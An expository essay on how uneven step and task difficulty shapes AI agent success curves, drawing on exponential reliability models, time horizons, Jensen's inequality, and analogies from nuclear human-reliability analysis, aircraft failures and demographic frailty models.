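# How uneven step and task difficulty bends AI success curves

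## The uniform-step model and its exponential curve

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as reading a file or running a command. Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones. Researchers plot this relationship as a success curve, which gives the probability of completing a task as a function of its length. They measure length in steps (n) or in human time (t), the time a skilled person takes to do the same task.

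The simplest model of this curve treats every step as equally hard, which makes success fall exponentially with task length. Steps and tasks actually vary in difficulty, so the average over many tasks can have a shape that no single task's curve has. To recognize this effect, readers need to understand the equal-difficulty case well, including some properties that look like findings about AI but follow from algebra alone.

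### From one step to a whole task

Call the step success rate r: the probability that one step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. Suppose the agent completes the task only if every step succeeds. The probability of getting through two steps is then the rate of the first times the rate of the second, and n steps give a product of n rates. That much is true of any chain. Two assumptions turn the product into a formula. Independence means that the outcome of one step has no bearing on the next, so a step has the same rate in the middle of a run as it has alone. Equality means that every step has the same r. The product is then

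$$\text{success over } n \text{ steps} = r^n$$

and this is the uniform-step model.

| Steps | r = 0.99 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 34.9% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.003% |

The two agents' success rates on a single step differ by only nine percentage points, which might be hard to detect in a short test. Over fifty steps, the stronger agent usually succeeds and the weaker one almost never does. Both columns follow the same curve, but the weaker agent's falls about ten times as fast, so its chance of completing 10 steps is about the same as the stronger agent's chance of completing 100.

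*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula in terms of the failure probability ε = 1 − r. The probability of success is exactly (1 − ε)^N, which never exceeds e^(−εN). This bound is useful for mental arithmetic when ε is small. For example, with a 1% failure rate over 100 steps, the bound is e^(−1), or 36.8%, and the exact value is 36.6%.

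The theory also depends on the requirement that every step succeed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states this as a separate assumption that the model never corrects itself. An agent that notices a bad edit and repairs it immediately still mostly fits the theory, because the step can be counted as a success and r can include the repair, but an agent that goes back twenty steps later to fix something does not.

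### Hazard and half-life

The hazard is the rate of failing at a given point of a task, given no failure before it. In the uniform-step model, it is 1 − r at every step. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, applies the same condition to machine parts by counting only the units that have not yet failed.

For a continuous length such as human time, r^n becomes e^(−λn), where λ = −ln r. If each step takes a person one minute, λ is also the hazard per minute, and success on a task of t minutes is e^(−λt). At r = 0.99, λ is 0.01005, almost the same as the 1% failure rate per step. NIST's *Exponential* notes that no other distribution has a constant failure rate, so a task's success curve is exactly exponential if and only if its hazard is constant.

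A constant hazard also makes the curve memoryless, so an agent that has completed 60 steps without an error is as likely to fail at step 61 as it was at step 1. The probability of success therefore halves over a fixed number of steps, wherever one starts counting. This half-life equals ln 2 / λ, which is 69 steps at r = 0.99 and 6.6 steps at r = 0.9. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord (2025) argues in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents behave roughly like this. In his example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

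The steps can differ in length. Ord points out that under a constant hazard, the chance of success depends only on the total human time. An hour of work has the same chance of success whether it is a single task, six equal parts, or one long stretch and dozens of very short ones. A step that takes a person twice as long and has a success rate of r² is equivalent to two ordinary steps. So when length means human time, steps are equally difficult if they carry the same risk of failure per minute. A hard step has a disproportionately high risk for the time a person would spend on it.

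### Horizons at different success levels

A time horizon is the human time of tasks at which an agent's fitted success rate equals a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. In the uniform-step model the horizon at level q follows from setting r^n equal to q and taking logarithms:

$$n_q = \frac{\ln q}{\ln r}$$

Sinha and colleagues derive the same expression and round it up to a whole number of steps. With r = 0.99, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, the 80% horizon is 22, and the 99% horizon is 1.

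When r is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the horizon. Raising r from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the 50% horizon to 138 steps, and raising it to 0.999 brings the horizon to 693. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that ever smaller gains in step accuracy can sustain exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. Small errors in estimating r also lead to large errors in the horizon. Someone who estimates r at 0.99 when it is really 0.98 will put the horizon at twice its true length.

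Divide one horizon by another and r drops out. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, for strong and weak agents alike, and in minutes as well as in steps. (A quick check: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so three stretches at 80% make roughly one stretch at 50%.) The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the model gives:

| Required success | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
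|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 10 seconds |

The lower rows matter most to anyone who wants to delegate work. The research organisation METR (2026), which publishes the best-known time horizons, cautions that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours, since some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. On the exponential curve, the agent with a two-hour 50% horizon has a 98% horizon of three and a half minutes.

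Those rows are also the hardest to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones for which reliable human times are hard to get, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If a fault in the setup makes 2% of the tasks at every length impossible, no agent can reach 99% at any length, and the horizon does not exist. The ratio of 1/69 can't replace the missing measurement, because it follows only from the exponential shape. If the real curve bends differently near the top, the 99% horizon could be several times longer or shorter than the table shows, even if the 50% horizon is the same.

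### Why the eye cannot judge the shape

Task lengths in these studies range from seconds to many hours, so researchers usually plot length on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances multiply the length by the same factor. This makes an exponential curve S-shaped, whereas on an ordinary axis it is steepest at the start and then flattens.

If an agent has a half-life of one hour, doubling the task length from one minute to two lowers its success rate by about one percentage point (98.9% to 97.7%). Doubling from 30 minutes to an hour lowers it by 21 points, and from one hour to two by 25. Doubling from eight hours to sixteen lowers it by less than half a point, because it is already near zero. Each doubling takes up the same width on a logarithmic time axis, so the curve is nearly flat, then drops, then flattens again. With x = ln t, success is exp(−λeˣ), which falls fastest where λt = 1,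 at a success rate of 1/e, or 37%.

METR fits a different S to its data, the log-logistic curve, a logistic function of the logarithm of human time with a slope β. Its steepest point on this axis is at 50%, so the two curves are not the same, and Ord is right that they nonetheless look alike when drawn this way. How alike is easy to compute. Give both the same 50% point and the same steepness there, which requires β = 2 ln 2, or about 1.39:

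| Task length, in half-lives | Exponential | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| 1/4 | 84.1% | 87.2% |
| 1/2 | 70.7% | 72.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 12.8% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5.3% |

For tasks up to twice the half-life, the two curves are never much more than three percentage points apart. If a study has twenty independent results in a band of lengths where the true success rate is 25%, the standard error of the observed rate is about ten points, so the data could easily fit either curve. The curves separate clearly only on the longest tasks, where successes are rare and test suites tend to have few tasks.

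A fairer plot shows the logarithm of the success rate against length on a linear axis. An exponential then becomes a straight line with slope −λ, and a falling or rising hazard appears as a bend. However, taking logarithms magnifies the noise where few successes remain, and a length band with no successes can't be plotted. Comparing the fits numerically is better than judging them by eye, but even a perfect measurement of the shape would not show what produces it.

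### Uneven steps, uneven tasks

Steps can differ in difficulty within a single task. A coding task might consist of thirty routine edits and one subtle bug. Reliability engineers have long had a formula for this, which NIST calls the series model. If the components fail independently and the first failure brings down the system, the system's reliability is the product of the component reliabilities, and its failure rate is the sum of their failure rates, however different the components are. For a task, the success rate is r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where each r is the success rate of one step. When the steps are unequal, the chance of having made no error so far no longer falls smoothly as the agent moves through the task. The final success rate alone doesn't show which steps were riskiest, because a chain of equal steps, each at the geometric mean of the actual rates, would have the same final rate.

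Step difficulty can also differ between tasks. Every step of one task might have a 0.99 chance of success, while every step of another task that takes a person just as long has a 0.9 chance. Each task has an exponential success curve, but averaging the curves produces one with a thicker tail than any exponential, as Ord acknowledges in a footnote. The hazard rate could therefore be constant within every task without appearing constant in the aggregate.

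Correlated errors break the model's assumption that steps are independent, rather than its assumption that they are equally hard. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that mean success across 23,392 agent runs fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones, a steeper drop for most models than the geometric baseline predicts. It suggests correlated errors as an explanation, but correlation alone is not enough if a single error is fatal, because clustering the same number of errors leaves more runs with none. For example, two steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed 81% of the time if they are independent, and 90% of the time if they always fail together. If longer tasks also had harder steps, success would drop steeply without any correlation.

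A pooled curve averages success over many different tasks, while a per-task success rate is the share of repeated runs of one task in which the agent succeeds. The uniform-step model gives every task of a given length the same success rate, r^n, so the pooled and per-task rates are equal. When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the pooled rate can differ from the per-task rates. A pooled success rate of 50% on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent succeeds half the time on each task, or that it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. METR lists this among the frequently asked questions about its time horizons, understandably, since the difference matters a great deal to someone with one particular two-hour task to delegate.

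The standard procedure collects data on individual tasks but reports a result pooled across tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and then fitted a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. The repeated runs provide evidence about each task's success rate. But the regression's only input is length, so it predicts the same success rate for every task of the same length, and the resulting horizon is a point on a pooled curve.

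## A chain with one hard step

If nine steps of a ten-step task each succeed 99% of the time and the other succeeds half the time, an agent's chance of finishing the task is 0.99⁹ × 0.5 = 0.457. The average success rate per step is 0.941, so the uniform-step model would predict 0.941¹⁰ = 0.544. That is almost nine percentage points too high, even if every step's success rate was measured correctly.

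Improving the hard step also raises the success rate more than improving the easy ones. If a developer perfects all nine easy steps, success rises from 0.457 to 0.5. Raising the hard step from 0.5 to 0.75, while leaving the easy steps unchanged, lifts success to 0.685. Raising the hard step to just 0.547 has the same effect as perfecting the other nine.

### The ceiling and the misleading average

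A chain's success rate is the product of its steps' success rates. Because none of those rates exceeds 1, the chain can't be more reliable than its hardest step, and it is equally reliable only if every other step is certain to succeed.

The averaged rate errs in a predictable direction too. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means says that

$$(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n)^{1/n} \le \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_n}{n}$$

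with equality only when all the rates are the same. Raising both sides to the power n turns the left side into the true success rate of the chain and the right side into the prediction from the average, so the prediction is never too low.

For a given average success rate per step, a chain is less likely to succeed when the rates differ. If two steps have rates m + d and m − d, their average is m, but their product is m² − d², which is below m² whenever the rates differ. In a longer chain of n steps, we can take one step above the average and one below it, and move their rates towards each other by equal amounts until one reaches the average. This leaves the sum unchanged and increases the product. After at most n − 1 such moves, every rate equals the average and the product is mⁿ, so the original product was below mⁿ.

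The shortfall depends on the square of d, so mild unevenness has little effect. A chain with five steps at 0.98 and five perfect ones has a success rate of 0.9039, and using the average rate of 0.99 for all ten steps gives 0.9044. The estimate from the average is far off only when some step is much worse than the rest.

The geometric mean of the step success rates, 0.925 in the ten-step example, would correctly predict success on the whole task. Counting how many steps an agent gets right gives the arithmetic mean, which is higher, so predictions based on that count are too high. This applies within one chain; averaging over different tasks causes an error in the opposite direction.

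### Which step repays improvement

Reliability engineers measure how much a component matters by its Birnbaum importance, named after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum. It is the derivative of the system's reliability R with respect to the reliability of that component. For a chain of steps,

$$I_i = \frac{\partial R}{\partial r_i} = \prod_{j \ne i} r_j = \frac{R}{r_i}$$

R is the same for every step, so the step with the lowest rate always has the highest importance. In the example, the hard step has an importance of 0.914 and each easy step has 0.461. Raising the hard step's success rate by one percentage point adds 0.91 points to the task's success rate, while the same improvement in an easy step adds 0.46 points.

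That is only a factor of two. The steps differ more in how much they can improve, since an easy step can gain one percentage point and the hard step can gain fifty. Perfecting step i adds R(1 − rᵢ)/rᵢ to the success rate, which is 0.457 for the hard step and 0.0046 for an easy one, or 99 times as much.

Importance doesn't measure how difficult a step is to improve, and the hard step may well be hard because nobody knows how to improve it. In a long enough chain, the easy steps together also matter more than the hard one. One step at 0.5 lowers the success rate about as much as 69 steps at 0.99, because a chain of 69 such steps succeeds about half the time. A task with a hundred steps at 0.99 and one at 0.5 has a success rate of 0.183. Halving the failure rate of the hard step raises this to 0.275, but halving the failure rate of every easy step raises it to 0.303, even though no single easy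 step is nearly as important as the hard one.

### Where the hard steps fall

A ten-step task is one point on a success curve. The curve's shape depends on how the hard steps are distributed across tasks of different lengths, and hard steps do not always bend it.

Suppose chance alone decides the difficulty of each step. Every step of every task has a 10% probability of being hard (0.5) and a 90% probability of being easy (0.99), independently of the other steps. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so average success over n steps is

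$$E[r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n] = E[r_1]\,E[r_2] \cdots E[r_n] = \bar r^{\,n}$$

where r̄ is the mean rate, 0.941. The curve is exactly exponential. At ten steps it gives 0.544, the same figure that was wrong for the task with exactly one hard step. It is right here because the number of hard steps now varies. About 35% of ten-step tasks have none and succeed 90% of the time, 39% have one and succeed 46% of the time, and the remainder have two or more. The tasks without a hard step pull the average up. A perfectly exponential curve can therefore come from tasks whose individual success rates differ enormously.

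If every task instead has exactly one hard step, whatever its length, a task of n steps succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. On a plot of the logarithm of success against length, this is a straight line with the same slope as for easy steps alone, but lower. Many real tasks might look like this, for instance if each begins with an ambiguous instruction that the agent has to interpret correctly.

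An analyst who assumes that the curve starts at 100% will misread it. Fitting the uniform-step model to the success rate of 0.457 at ten steps gives a step success rate of 0.925 and predicts 2% success at fifty steps, but the actual figure is 31%. A hard step also changes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. If the hard step has a success rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the 80% horizon is 12.7 steps and the 50% horizon is 59.5 steps, a ratio of 0.21 compared with 0.32 in the uniform-step model. With the hard step at 0.5, the agent has no 80% horizon because its success rate can't exceed 50% at any length.

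The curve bends upward if a longer task is more likely to contain a hard decision but never contains more than one. Let q be the probability of meeting the decision at any given step, if it has not come up already, and h the probability of getting it right. All other steps are safe. The agent avoids the decision for n steps with probability (1 − q)ⁿ and then succeeds for certain. Otherwise it succeeds with probability h. Adding the two cases gives

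$$\text{success over } n \text{ steps} = h + (1-h)(1-q)^n$$

With h = 0.3 and q = 0.05, success is 0.72 at ten steps and 0.35 at fifty, then levels off at 0.3. An exponential curve with the same ten-step value would fall to 0.19 at fifty steps.

The hazard falls along this curve, from 3.5% at the first step to 2.9% at the eleventh and 0.8% at the fifty-first. It falls because a run that has survived fifty steps has probably already passed the decision, not because the agent is getting better. Within any one task, the hazard is zero at every step except the decision. The smooth decline appears only because the decision comes at different points in different tasks.

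The plateau depends heavily on the other steps being safe. If every step also carries its own 1% risk of failure, success at fifty steps drops from 0.35 to 0.21 and keeps falling by 1% of its value with each additional step.

Hard steps that come late bend the curve the other way. Say that the first twenty steps of any task succeed at 0.99 and all later ones at 0.95, perhaps because short tasks consist of setup and only longer ones get to the difficult part. The hazard then rises from 1% to 5% after step 20, and success falls from 0.82 at twenty steps to 0.18 at fifty. (An agent whose step accuracy falls during a run would produce the same curve on steps of equal difficulty.)

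This works only if the longer tasks contain more hard steps. Moving a hard step within a task of fixed length doesn't change the chance of finishing, which is the product of the steps' success rates in any order. In the ten-step task, an agent has a 91% chance of getting past step nine if the hard step comes last and a 46% chance if it comes first, but it finishes 46% of the time in both cases.

| Arrangement of steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Shape against length |
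|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step hard with probability 0.1 | 54% | 4.8% | 0.2% | Exponential |
| Exactly one hard step in every task | 46% | 31% | 18% | Exponential from a lower start |
| At most one hard decision, other steps safe | 72% | 35% | 30% | Falls to a plateau |
| Harder steps after step 20 | 90% | 18% | 1.4% | Drops faster after step 20 |

### Separate error rates for each step

Analysts of human error have long worked with steps of unequal difficulty. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the best-known method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Laboratories, 1983). An analyst splits a procedure into small actions and lists the errors an operator could make in each. The analyst then takes a probability for each kind of error from the handbook, adjusts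 it for the working conditions, and multiplies the probabilities along the chain.

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), a companion guide, applies the method to a small leak of reactor coolant. Its example starts with an operator who has to keep the coolant's pressure and temperature within safe limits. The operator reads the pressure from a chart recorder, with an error probability of 0.006, and the temperature from a digital display, at 0.001. Checking both against a curve on a graph has an error probability of 0.01. The probability of forgetting an item in a long written procedure that has no boxes to tick is also 0.01. Most people would put reading the recorder, the display and the graph in the same category, but their error probabilities differ by up to a factor of ten.

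Bell and Swain then multiply the probabilities of reading errors by five, because the operator is monitoring changing values under stress, and double those for errors in simpler actions. They also assume that a second operator in the control room catches about half the mistakes. With these adjustments, the error probability is 0.026 for the graph and 0.015 for the chart recorder. The chance of complete success over the nine steps that can cause the response to fail is 0.918.

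The two reading errors make up about half of the summed error probability, so Bell and Swain test how much reducing them would help. They start from a success rate of 0.927, which includes the benefit of an alarm that reminds the operator to act on a low water level. Replacing the chart recorder with a digital meter raises the rate to 0.940, making the graph easier to read raises it to 0.945, and doing both raises it to 0.958. Improving the worst step again helps most, although only slightly more than improving the second-worst.

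Averaging the error probabilities of these nine steps barely changes the predicted success rate. With their mean of 0.0094, the uniform-step model predicts 0.9187, compared with the exact 0.9185. The individual error probabilities range from 0.001 to 0.026, but all are so small that the steps succeed at nearly the same rate. The gap is large in the ten-step example because one of its steps fails half the time.

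The treatment of the second operator matters far more. If the two operators erred independently, both would misread the graph with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. Bell and Swain judge that the second operator mostly relies on the first, which makes the joint error about ten times as likely. The same problem arises when one AI model checks another's work, since the check catches far fewer errors if the same things confuse both models.

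These numbers are estimates, as Bell and Swain acknowledge. Most of the handbook's probabilities are extrapolations from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and its uncertainty ranges are based on judgement. The example shows how to reason about unequal steps, but it is weak evidence of how unequal steps are in practice.

### Do language models fail at a few hard steps?

The most explicit case that errors concentrate concerns tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, respond to a familiar argument that long outputs are doomed because even a small error rate per token compounds. They divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a remainder that grammar and context largely determine. Their model has two error rates:

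$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If e_non is close to zero, reliability depends almost entirely on how k grows with length. Arbuzov and colleagues consider three possibilities. If k stops growing, success levels off, as it does with a single hard decision among safe steps. If k grows with the square root of n, success follows a stretched exponential, so quadrupling the length squares the success rate (in the uniform-step model, doubling is enough). If k grows with the logarithm of n, success follows a power law, so each doubling of length multiplies the success rate by the same factor.

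The algebra is sound, but the evidence for slow growth in k is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, but a token can depend on distant context without being difficult, and vice versa. Worse, a fixed share of 9% means that k grows in proportion to n, so the formula becomes an exponential again, with a gentler slope. Arbuzov and colleagues also describe k/n as small and stable in one part of the paper and hypothesize in another that k grows more slowly than n. These can't both be true over a wide range of lengths.

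They also point to majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. This raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, and they argue that errors spread evenly over tokens could not explain the gain. Evenly spread errors could explain it, however. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right answer will usually be the most common one, wherever in the reasoning the errors occurred. The gain shows that the errors differ between attempts, but not that they come from a few tokens.

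Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and they leave the link between tokens and agent steps to future work. Their model is best read as a hypothesis about which curves are possible.

Research on agents is more directly relevant because it tries to find the step at which a failed run went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or even hundreds of steps in which only one early decision introduces the fatal error. This resembles a chain with one hard step, but the paper uses the description to motivate a method and does not measure the pattern. The usual definitions would also identify a single decisive step in almost any failed run.

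*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), for example, defines the decisive step as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. Each of the 184 failed runs in its dataset therefore has exactly one decisive step. *DCFA* (2026) also requires that correcting the mistake could reverse the failure. This is more demanding because a run with two unrelated fatal mistakes still fails after someone corrects the first. *FALAT* (2026) uses a similar criterion but allows more than one decisive step.

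In a chain of equally hard steps, every failed run also has a first fatal error, and it tends to come early. If each step of a hundred-step task succeeds 95% of the time, half of the failed runs have their first error within the first fourteen steps. So even a reliable finding that one early decision ruined each run would not show whether the chain had one hard step or many equally hard ones.

Checking whether repeated runs of the same task fail at the same step would distinguish a chain with one hard step from a chain of equal steps. If the hard step in the ten-step example comes fifth, the first error occurs there in 88% of failed runs. In a chain of ten equal steps with the same overall success rate, no step accounts for more than 14% of first errors. A dozen failed runs of one task would usually be enough to show the difference.

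Correcting errors would provide a second test. Suppose the agent carries on after an error and later errors are independent of it. In the chain with the hard step, only 8% of failed runs contain two or more errors, so correcting one step would rescue almost all of them. In the chain of equal steps, 31% contain two or more. In practice, one mistake often causes others. *DeFA* (2026) describes failures in which an early misreading leads to a series of later symptoms. A researcher who counted every wrong step as a separate error would underestimate how concentrated the causes are.

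Existing datasets are poorly suited to either test. A collection of failed runs cannot give a step's error rate because it leaves out the runs in which the agent got that step right. The decisive step is also hard to locate. According to the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), even frontier models did very badly on Who&When, a benchmark for this task. *FALAT* and *DeFA* both report better accuracy than earlier methods. People have trouble with the task too, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* notes that step labels are often ambiguous because choosing the decisive step can require expertise in the subject.

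The broadest study of how agents fail gives little support to the idea that failures come from a single hard step. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and simulated robotics tasks. They sorted failures into seven categories and let them overlap, because an agent can forget a constraint, misjudge the state of its environment and build on earlier mistakes in one run. Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer. A forgotten constraint is hard to assign to any one step, and the risk of forgetting plausibly grows as the agent does more after reading the instruction.

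Failures can still be concentrated at one step when their categories overlap, because a single bad decision can fall under several categories. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label the failures and compared its labels with those of human experts on 40 runs. The agreement was good (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance) and higher than the 0.61 between human annotators. But the labels describe only the kind of failure, so they don't show whether an agent that attempts the same task again will fail at the same step.

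## A pool of tasks with different failure rates

When tasks differ in difficulty, average success over the pool is higher than the average step success rate would predict, whereas unequal steps within a task make its success rate lower. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks in a pool have r = 0.99 at every step and the other half have r = 0.9. Each task follows the uniform-step model exactly. At ten steps, the agent succeeds on 90.4% of the easy tasks and 34.9% of the hard ones, so pooled success is 62.7%. The average step success rate is 0.945, and the uniform-step model with that rate predicts 56.8%.

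| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Pooled success | 0.945ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.627 | 0.568 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.005 | 0.305 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.00003 | 0.183 | 0.003 |

By fifty steps, the hard tasks contribute almost nothing to pooled success, so it is about half the success rate on easy tasks. The prediction from the average rate is too low by a factor of five at fifty steps and about fifty at a hundred. Fitting the uniform-step model to the pooled result at ten steps helps only a little. The fit gives r = 0.954 and predicts 9.7% success at fifty steps, less than a third of the true figure.

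The pooled curve also has no fixed half-life. The success rate halves over the first 17 steps, and the next halving takes 52 more. After that, each halving takes about 69 steps, which is the half-life of the easy tasks.

### Jensen's inequality

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Jensen's inequality, named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. For any n above 1, rⁿ is a convex function of r, so

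$$E[r^n] \ge (E[r])^n$$

where E is the average over tasks. The left side is the pooled success rate and the right side is the prediction from the average rate. They are equal only at a single step or when every task has the same r.

At two steps, the gap is exactly the variance of r across tasks. In the example that is 0.045² ≈ 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point, which is too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. For short tasks of n steps, the gap is roughly n(n − 1)/2 times the variance times the average r to the power n − 2. At ten steps this gives 0.058, close to the true gap of 0.059.

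The error inside a single chain comes from the same inequality. The chain's success depends on the geometric mean of its steps' success rates, and the logarithm, which turns the product of those rates into a sum, curves the opposite way from rⁿ. A hard step lowers the chance of success on every run of its task, while a hard task doesn't affect the agent's runs on easy tasks.

A pool can have both kinds of unevenness, and the shape of its curve then depends on how long difficulty persists. If the difficulty of each step is random and independent of the other steps, the pooled curve is exactly exponential, as in the earlier example of steps that are each hard with probability 0.1. In the present pool, difficulty lasts for the whole task. In an intermediate case, tasks consist of five-step blocks, and each block is independently and randomly assigned r = 0.99 or r = 0.9 for all its steps. Average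 success is then 0.594 at ten steps and 0.074 at fifty, much closer to the exponential than to the pool of uniformly easy and uniformly hard tasks. Pooling thickens the tail a great deal only if some tasks are easy throughout.

### How the pooled hazard falls

At the first step the pooled hazard is 5.5%, the average of 1% for easy tasks and 10% for hard ones. It then falls, even though each task's hazard stays the same, because failures remove runs on hard tasks faster than runs on easy ones. Of the runs that get through ten steps, 72% are on easy tasks, so the pooled hazard at step 11 is 0.72 × 1% + 0.28 × 10%, or 3.5%. Of the runs that get through fifty steps, 99% are on easy tasks, and the pooled hazard is down to 1.1%.

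The general argument is short. Let each task have its own constant hazard λ, so that its success curve is e^(−λt). The pooled curve S(t) is the average of these curves. Its hazard is the rate at which S falls, divided by S:

$$h(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)} = \frac{E[\lambda e^{-\lambda t}]}{E[e^{-\lambda t}]}$$

The factor e^(−λt) is the share of runs at hazard λ that have survived to t, so h(t) is the average hazard among the surviving runs. Write E_t for an average over those survivors. Differentiating the fraction gives

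$$h'(t) = -\left(E_t[\lambda^2] - E_t[\lambda]^2\right) = -\mathrm{Var}_t(\lambda)$$

A variance is never negative, so the pooled hazard never rises, and it falls as long as the surviving runs have different hazards. In the two-group pool, it falls at first by about 0.23 percentage points per step. After fifty steps, it falls by less than 0.01 points per step because hardly any hard tasks remain.

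*Unobserved population heterogeneity* (Vaupel and Missov, 2014) reviews these formulas for demographers and gives a version that also allows individual hazards to change over time. In this version, the slope of the population's hazard equals the average slope of the individual hazards minus the variance of those hazards. The population's hazard therefore rises more slowly, or falls faster, than the individual hazards do on average.

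### Air conditioners on jet aircraft

Engineers met this effect long before anyone plotted the success of AI agents. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in *Technometrics* in 2000), Frank Proschan, then at Boeing, analyzed failures of air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet aircraft. For each aircraft, the times between failures followed an exponential distribution, so its failure rate was constant, but the rates differed between aircraft. When Proschan pooled the times, the failure rate seemed to fall the longer a system had run, as if air conditioners improved with use.

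Proschan explained the pooled result with a theorem slightly more general than he needed. If no distribution in a mixture has a rising failure rate, the mixture doesn't have one either. The slope formula gives the same result, because the average individual slope is then zero or negative and subtracting a variance can't raise it.

The data are still a standard teaching example. R Documentation's *acfail* page describes 213 intervals, in hours, between failures on Boeing 720s. Lindqvist (2005), in *Lecture Week 10 Supplement*, counts 13 aircraft but 17 systems, because he treats a system as new after a major overhaul. He prints the intervals for five of the systems. One aircraft's average time between failures fell from 142 hours before its overhaul to 35 hours after it, while another's rose from 71 hours to 143.

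The 58 intervals that Lindqvist prints show how small the effect on a pooled curve can be. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and a mixture of different exponentials has a standard deviation larger than its mean. In these intervals the standard deviation is only about 5% above the mean, well within what chance would produce from a single exponential. Differences between systems can be easier to detect when we know which system each failure came from. A likelihood-ratio test of whether the five systems share one average interval gives a p-value of about 0.015.

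### Death rates and frailty

Demographers face a harder version of Proschan's problem, because each person dies only once, so nobody can measure one person's death rate by repetition. According to *The Deviant Dynamics*, a chapter on the death rates of mixed populations, several researchers discovered the mathematics independently. Demographers now use the approach of Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), from *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*. They gave each person a frailty, a hidden multiplier on the standard death rate for that person's age. Frail people tend to die first, so the average frailty of the survivors declines with age.

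Vaupel and colleagues concluded from this that standard life tables, which ignore frailty, underestimate how fast individuals age, overestimate current life expectancy, and understate past progress against mortality. The tables understate progress because better health keeps more of the frail alive into old age, where they raise their age group's death rate.

The best-known application is to mortality in old age. Death rates rise roughly exponentially from middle age onwards, as Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825, but the rise slows after about age 80. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review, notes that a model in which people differ in frailty reproduces this pattern. Each person's hazard keeps rising exponentially, while the population's hazard follows an S-shaped logistic curve and levels off. If individual hazards grow at a rate b and frailty has a squared coefficient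 of variation γ (its variance divided by the square of its mean), the population's hazard levels off at b/γ, according to the formulas in Vaupel and Missov. With b = 0.1 per year and γ = 0.2, for example, the plateau is 0.5 per year.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects cases in which a population's hazard gives a misleading picture of its members' hazards. The simplest has two groups with constant hazards of 0.06 and 0.01, and 80% of people start in the high-risk group. The pooled hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.014 by time 75. Vaupel and Yashin suggest that a similar mix might explain why released prisoners become less likely to reoffend as time passes. Perhaps some have reformed and others never will, so the group's rate falls even though no individual's risk changes.

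Another of their cases concerns divorce, where rates first rise and then fall with the length of a marriage. That could happen if some couples are immune and the risk for the rest rises steadily, so that no individual marriage goes through a "seven-year itch". The same selection can distort the results of a randomised trial. If a treatment lowers the hazard of frail patients only, its measured effect on the hazard fades over time, even though the treatment works as well as it did at the start, because both the treated and untreated groups increasingly consist of robust patients.

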